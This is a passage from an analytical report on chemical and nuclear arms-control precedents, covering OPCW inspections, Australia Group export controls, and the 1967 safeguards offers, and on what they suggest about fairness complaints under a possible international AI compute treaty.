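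| Schedule 3: chemicals made in large amounts | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 in 31 states | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Ingredients for many drugs and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 in 80 states | 137 |

These levels work like duty thresholds, because a company may produce more than 200 tonnes of phosgene if it accepts inspection. Schedule 1 chemicals also have a ceiling, which is the same for the United States and Malta. No state may hold more than one tonne of them in total, and it may use them only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against chemical weapons.

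The duties are far from equal in practice. Eighty members have at least one site open to industrial inspection, and the other 113 have none. A country that builds its first large chemical plant starts receiving inspectors under the same rules as Germany or China. Similarly, a follower state would take on duties when it first crossed a compute threshold.

The main burden of inspections has also moved over time, from the owners of chemical weapons to countries with large chemical industries, above all China. The OPCW had carried out 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons by the end of August 2025, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. But such inspections made up only 13 percent of the OPCW's total in 2024, because the declared stockpiles were gone. The other 87 percent were at industrial sites.

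### Which plants the inspectors visit

The OPCW can't visit all 5,072 sites, so it selects some each year. Its selection methods have led to disputes, because some countries have more plants than others, so treating every country equally means treating plants unequally.

Gulay and Forman (2015), in *Data Analytics and the CWC*, explain how the OPCW used to choose which plants making other organic chemicals to inspect. It first drew a country, with equal odds for each, and then drew a plant in that country. If a country with two plants and a country with 500 each received one inspection, a plant would have a 50 percent chance of a visit in the first and a 0.2 percent chance in the second. The method looked fair between governments but was much harder on companies in countries with few plants.

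In 2008 the OPCW began drawing individual plants for inspection. A plant's chances now depend partly on how many plants the country has and partly on the plant's relevance, which the OPCW calculates from factors such as output and product type. Countries with more plants therefore receive more inspections, but the treaty limits each country's combined inspections at Schedule 3 and other chemical plants to three plus 5 percent of its declared plants, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 plants can get four inspections, or one for every five plants, while a country with 1,000 can get 20, or one for every 50.

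The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows the effect of this limit by comparing each region's share of the other organic chemical plants with its share of the inspections planned for 2022.

| Region | Share of inspectable plants | Share of planned inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 59% | 51% |
| Western Europe and others, including the United States | 31% | 32% |
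| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5% | 8% |
| Eastern Europe | 4% | 8% |
| Africa | 1% | 1% |

The random draw closely followed the number of plants in each country, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation fell to 0.89 after the OPCW applied the limit and moved the surplus inspections to other countries. The limit protects the countries with the largest industries, so they bear less of the burden than they would under the convention's thresholds alone.

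Some members complained that inspectors kept returning to the same plants. The OPCW changed its method in 2019 to make quick return visits less likely, but the problem will be hard to eliminate. Three-quarters of the countries with inspectable plants have few or no unvisited plants left, while four or five will still have many for years. Members also want inspections spread across many countries, and the guideline is to inspect sites in at least half of the countries that have them, and preferably 60 percent, each year. The 2022 plan reached 53 percent.

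These disputes over how to share out the work haven't stopped members from accepting inspections or paying for them. Industrial inspections fell from 241 in 2019 to 82 in 2020, during the pandemic, and recovered to 200 by 2024. Members have agreed to return to 241 in 2027, which the UK government welcomed in its *Statement to the 30th session of the conference of states parties*.

China has the world's largest chemical industry and received 33 industrial inspections a year for three years running, about one in six of all industrial inspections in 2024. At least 13 a year must have been at Schedule 1 and 2 sites, since inspections of all other sites are limited to 20 a year. According to China Daily, China had received 701 inspections of all kinds by the end of 2024, more than any other member. Chinese diplomats present this record as proof of good conduct. China wants to reform industrial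 inspections to match the present state of the industry, but it doesn't claim that the convention singles it out.

This is some evidence against the view that a size threshold will always seem discriminatory to the states above it. But the inspections are fairly light. At a Schedule 3 plant, inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would at first have continuous access to the chips in monitored facilities, and the United States and China would have to stop their largest training runs. China's tolerance of day-long inspections at chemical plants doesn't show that it would accept these terms.

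### The Australia Group and Article XI

Developing countries have objected much more to export controls than to industrial inspections. In 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, Australia brought together exporting countries to stop their companies from supplying chemical weapons programs. The Australia Group now includes 42 countries and the European Union. Members agree on lists of chemicals and equipment that need an export license, though each government makes its own licensing decisions. They tell each other about refusals and normally consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. A buyer refused by one member may therefore be unable to buy from the others.

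The controls also apply to exports to members of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose a company in Pakistan wants corrosion-resistant reactors for a pesticide plant. Pakistan has joined the convention and accepts its inspections, but a German supplier still needs a license to sell the reactors and may not get one.

Critics of the Australia Group's export controls base their case on Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members may not maintain restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with the convention and would hinder trade or scientific development in chemistry for peaceful purposes. In August 1992, near the end of the negotiations, Australia told the other delegations on the group's behalf that its members would review their controls, with the aim of removing them for countries that fully complied with the convention. More than thirty years later, the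 group still meets and maintains its control lists.

In November 2025 Uganda delivered the *Statement on Behalf of the Members of the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM)* for China and the movement, a large group of developing countries. Five consecutive paragraphs on Article XI call for more transfers of technology, material and equipment, and for the removal of "discriminatory restrictions such as unilateral coercive measures". The statement doesn't name the Australia Group, and its wording also covers broader economic sanctions. *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*, from the Indian defense research institute IDSA, describes a related suspicion among some members, who regard the word "nonproliferation" itself as part of a Western plan for trade controls that could come at the expense of cooperation.

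#### Replies to the complaint

Supporters of the controls point to Article I, which forbids members to help anyone acquire chemical weapons. They argue that a government can't keep that promise without checking what its companies export. On this reading, Article XI protects only trade that is compatible with Article I, and governments use licensing to determine which exports qualify.

They can also point out that joining the convention doesn't prove that a country complies with it, so exporters can't safely rely on membership. Syria joined in 2013 and later had to amend its original declaration 20 times. The additions included a production facility, four research sites and activities involving six chemical warfare agents. At the end of 2024, 19 of the 26 issues that inspectors had raised were still open.

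Of the 807 chemical transfers between members in 2023 that were large enough to declare, 567 had discrepancies in the reports. Many may be bookkeeping errors, but inspectors can't easily follow a chemical if the exporter and importer report different amounts.

A further reply is that licensing hardly affects ordinary trade. Members did report large transfers for 2023, about 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals among 124 countries, but this total doesn't count buyers whom suppliers refused, buyers who didn't bother to apply, or any equipment.

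Syria's case justifies controls on a country whose declarations are inconsistent. It is a weaker argument for refusing sales to a country with a good inspection record, since the exporters offered in 1992 to work toward removing controls on such countries. The basic disagreement is over whether compliance should give a country the right to buy or only let it apply for permission.

#### Training instead of equipment

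The OPCW runs its own programs under Article XI. Between August 2024 and August 2025 it held 35 training events and workshops for 882 people from 122 countries, and supported 23 research projects and ten fellowships, according to the OPCW's *Progress Made and Review of the Status of Implementation of Article XI* (2025). Its best-known program has trained 639 chemists and engineers since it began, partly through placements at chemical plants. Another program transfers used laboratory equipment between countries but depends mainly on donations.

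These programs are useful to the people who attend them, but they don't get anyone an export license. The OPCW's framework for Article XI also includes the fullest possible exchange of chemicals and equipment, which takes up less than one page of the report. The Non-Aligned Movement and China want more money for the programs too, and complain that the OPCW moved considerable sums out of them between 2018 and 2024.

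An AI treaty could easily repeat this pattern. Its members might offer Kenya courses in AI safety and some free computing time, while American officials still decided whether to license sales of advanced chips to Kenya. Kenya might welcome the courses and still object to the licensing.

India's experience suggests that membership in a suppliers' group can change a government's position. India had long criticized the Australia Group as discriminatory, but joined it in January 2018. It gained a say over the group's export control lists and a better standing as a buyer, while its inspection duties under the convention stayed the same. India was also trying to get into the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports, so it may have joined the Australia Group to help that bid rather than because it had changed its mind about fairness.

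### Who decides at the OPCW

A 41-member Executive Council, elected by region, oversees the OPCW's work. Some seats normally go to countries with large chemical industries, so many of the countries that are inspected most also help to supervise the inspections. Any country in the treaty can request a challenge inspection of another, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours.

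This rule is almost the reverse of the one in the later draft by Scher and colleagues, under which either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. Governments have never requested a challenge inspection under the convention, possibly because they fear a diplomatic quarrel or a request aimed at them in return. The rule's fairness in a serious dispute is therefore untested.

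Sharing power widely at the OPCW hasn't ended complaints about how it is run. In a November 2025 statement, China criticized the "easy resort to voting" and accused unnamed members of forming a "governance clique". It wants decisions by consensus and a council that better reflects the world's regions. China is hardly a weak state at the OPCW, since it pays more than 20 percent of the budget, according to China (2025). It complains because other members can outvote it. They can outvote Russia too, which lost its council seat in a 2023 election.

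A council of two would spare China this problem in an AI treaty, but it would give every other member reason to complain. The OPCW's experience suggests that negotiators can't satisfy everyone, because the rules that keep a large state from blocking a decision also let smaller states outvote it.

### The American and British offers of 1967

Two nuclear-weapon states accepted extra duties under nuclear safeguards to answer complaints that the rules were unfair. The Non-Proliferation Treaty would exempt nuclear-weapon states from inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, so West Germany, Japan and other industrial countries feared that their companies would fall behind. Inspections might interrupt work at a German reactor or reveal its design, while American competitors went uninspected.

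President Lyndon Johnson responded on December 2, 1967, during the treaty negotiations, that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". He offered to let the agency inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer two days later.

The offers became binding agreements slowly, the British one in 1978 and the American one in 1980. France, the Soviet Union and China made their own offers during the 1980s. Under the American agreement, the United States gives the agency a list of eligible sites, and the agency chooses which ones to inspect. The United States can remove a site from the list.

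The list has contained more than 200 sites, but the agency has inspected only a few at a time. At first it inspected mainly power reactors and fuel plants. In the 1990s it turned to plutonium and uranium that the United States no longer needed for weapons, and in recent years its regular inspections have centered on a plutonium store at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina.

The agency had a good reason to inspect so little in the United States. Inspectors in Japan check that nobody is diverting plutonium to a bomb, but the United States may legally make bombs, so checking one of its power reactors proves much less. The agency had a limited budget and preferred to spend it where an inspection could reveal a violation.

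#### Whether the complaint faded

West Germany ratified the treaty in 1975 and Japan in 1976, before either the British or the American agreement had taken effect. A promise of equal treatment therefore seems to have been enough, at least together with other changes. In 1971 the agency had adopted a model agreement that concentrated routine inspections on selected points in a plant and protected commercial secrets. This directly reduced the burden on German and Japanese companies, so it's hard to tell how much the offers contributed to ratification.

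After that, the commercial complaint lost most of its force. The wider charge of discrimination remained, because opening a few power plants to inspectors didn't change who was allowed to have nuclear weapons. At the treaty's 2010 review conference, members were still asking for more inspections of civilian plants in the nuclear-weapon states. Brazil has refused stricter inspections until those states make more progress on disarmament. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons.

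Access to technology also remained a grievance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded after India's first nuclear test, restricts exports much as the Australia Group does. Developing countries argue that its controls interfere with their right to peaceful nuclear technology even when they accept full inspections.

### How far the comparison reaches

Both cases support part of the argument that thresholds can end a double standard. Other states seem more willing to accept duties when the strongest states accept them too, and the chemical case suggests that a large state can accept being inspected the most. But neither shows that heavier duties on the strongest states settle complaints about export limits or decision-making. If a treaty put all the inspectors in America and China but denied chips to Malaysia, Malaysia could make the same argument that Article XI's defenders make now.

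The argument would probably be stronger for chips than for chemicals. Belfield finds that each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Each refusal to supply the most advanced chips would do more damage because a country may have no other source, whereas a country refused a chemical reactor can often try another supplier or build one.

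An AI ceiling also differs from earlier treaties in what governments would give up. The United States and Russia destroyed chemical weapons that belonged to their governments and had lost much of their military value, since both countries still had nuclear weapons. The largest AI models belong to private companies that earn money from them. Chemical companies, which are also private, accepted inspections, but the convention left their main products legal. An AI ceiling would forbid the next version of a developer's main product, so the developer would have far more reason to lobby against the treaty than chemical companies did, and its government might agree.

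AI technology is changing faster than chemical weapons technology. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first added to its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, 22 years after the treaty took effect. They added Novichok nerve agents. An AI treaty might have to lower its compute thresholds every year as training methods improved. Each change would bring new countries under the rules and reopen the argument over who decides.

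Negotiators could also list the chemicals that worried them. A laboratory can identify sarin by its structure, and sarin made in 2026 is no more poisonous than sarin made in 1990. There is no comparable list of dangerous AI models, and training compute is only a rough substitute for one. Two governments that agree on the treaty's purpose could still disagree about whether a particular model should fall above the threshold, so complaints about duties could last longer than they have for chemical weapons.

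### An observation that would separate the complaints

Governments often make several complaints at once, so their speeches are a poor guide to what would satisfy them. A better test would change only one thing. Suppose an AI treaty required the same inspections of clusters in Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia, and none had a vote on its council. Then suppose that in the second year, suppliers guaranteed Malaysia a fixed number of chips, Brazil got a vote, and Indonesia got neither.

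If Malaysia's resistance fell while Indonesia's stayed the same, access to technology was probably the main grievance. If only Brazil's fell, the problem was more likely who made the decisions. If neither Malaysia nor Brazil changed its behavior, the inspections themselves might be too burdensome, and the treaty's members could test that by raising the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in one group of countries.

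Resistance should be measured by conduct, such as delaying inspectors, refusing to ratify amendments or buying chips outside the system, rather than by complaints. A government that depends on a yearly delivery of chips may stop complaining only because it's afraid of losing them. For that reason, the guarantee would have to be hard to withdraw, and the observation would have to last several years. Three countries would be too few to rule out other explanations, such as an election or a trade dispute with the United States, but the same pattern across many members would be stronger evidence than either the chemical or the nuclear case.
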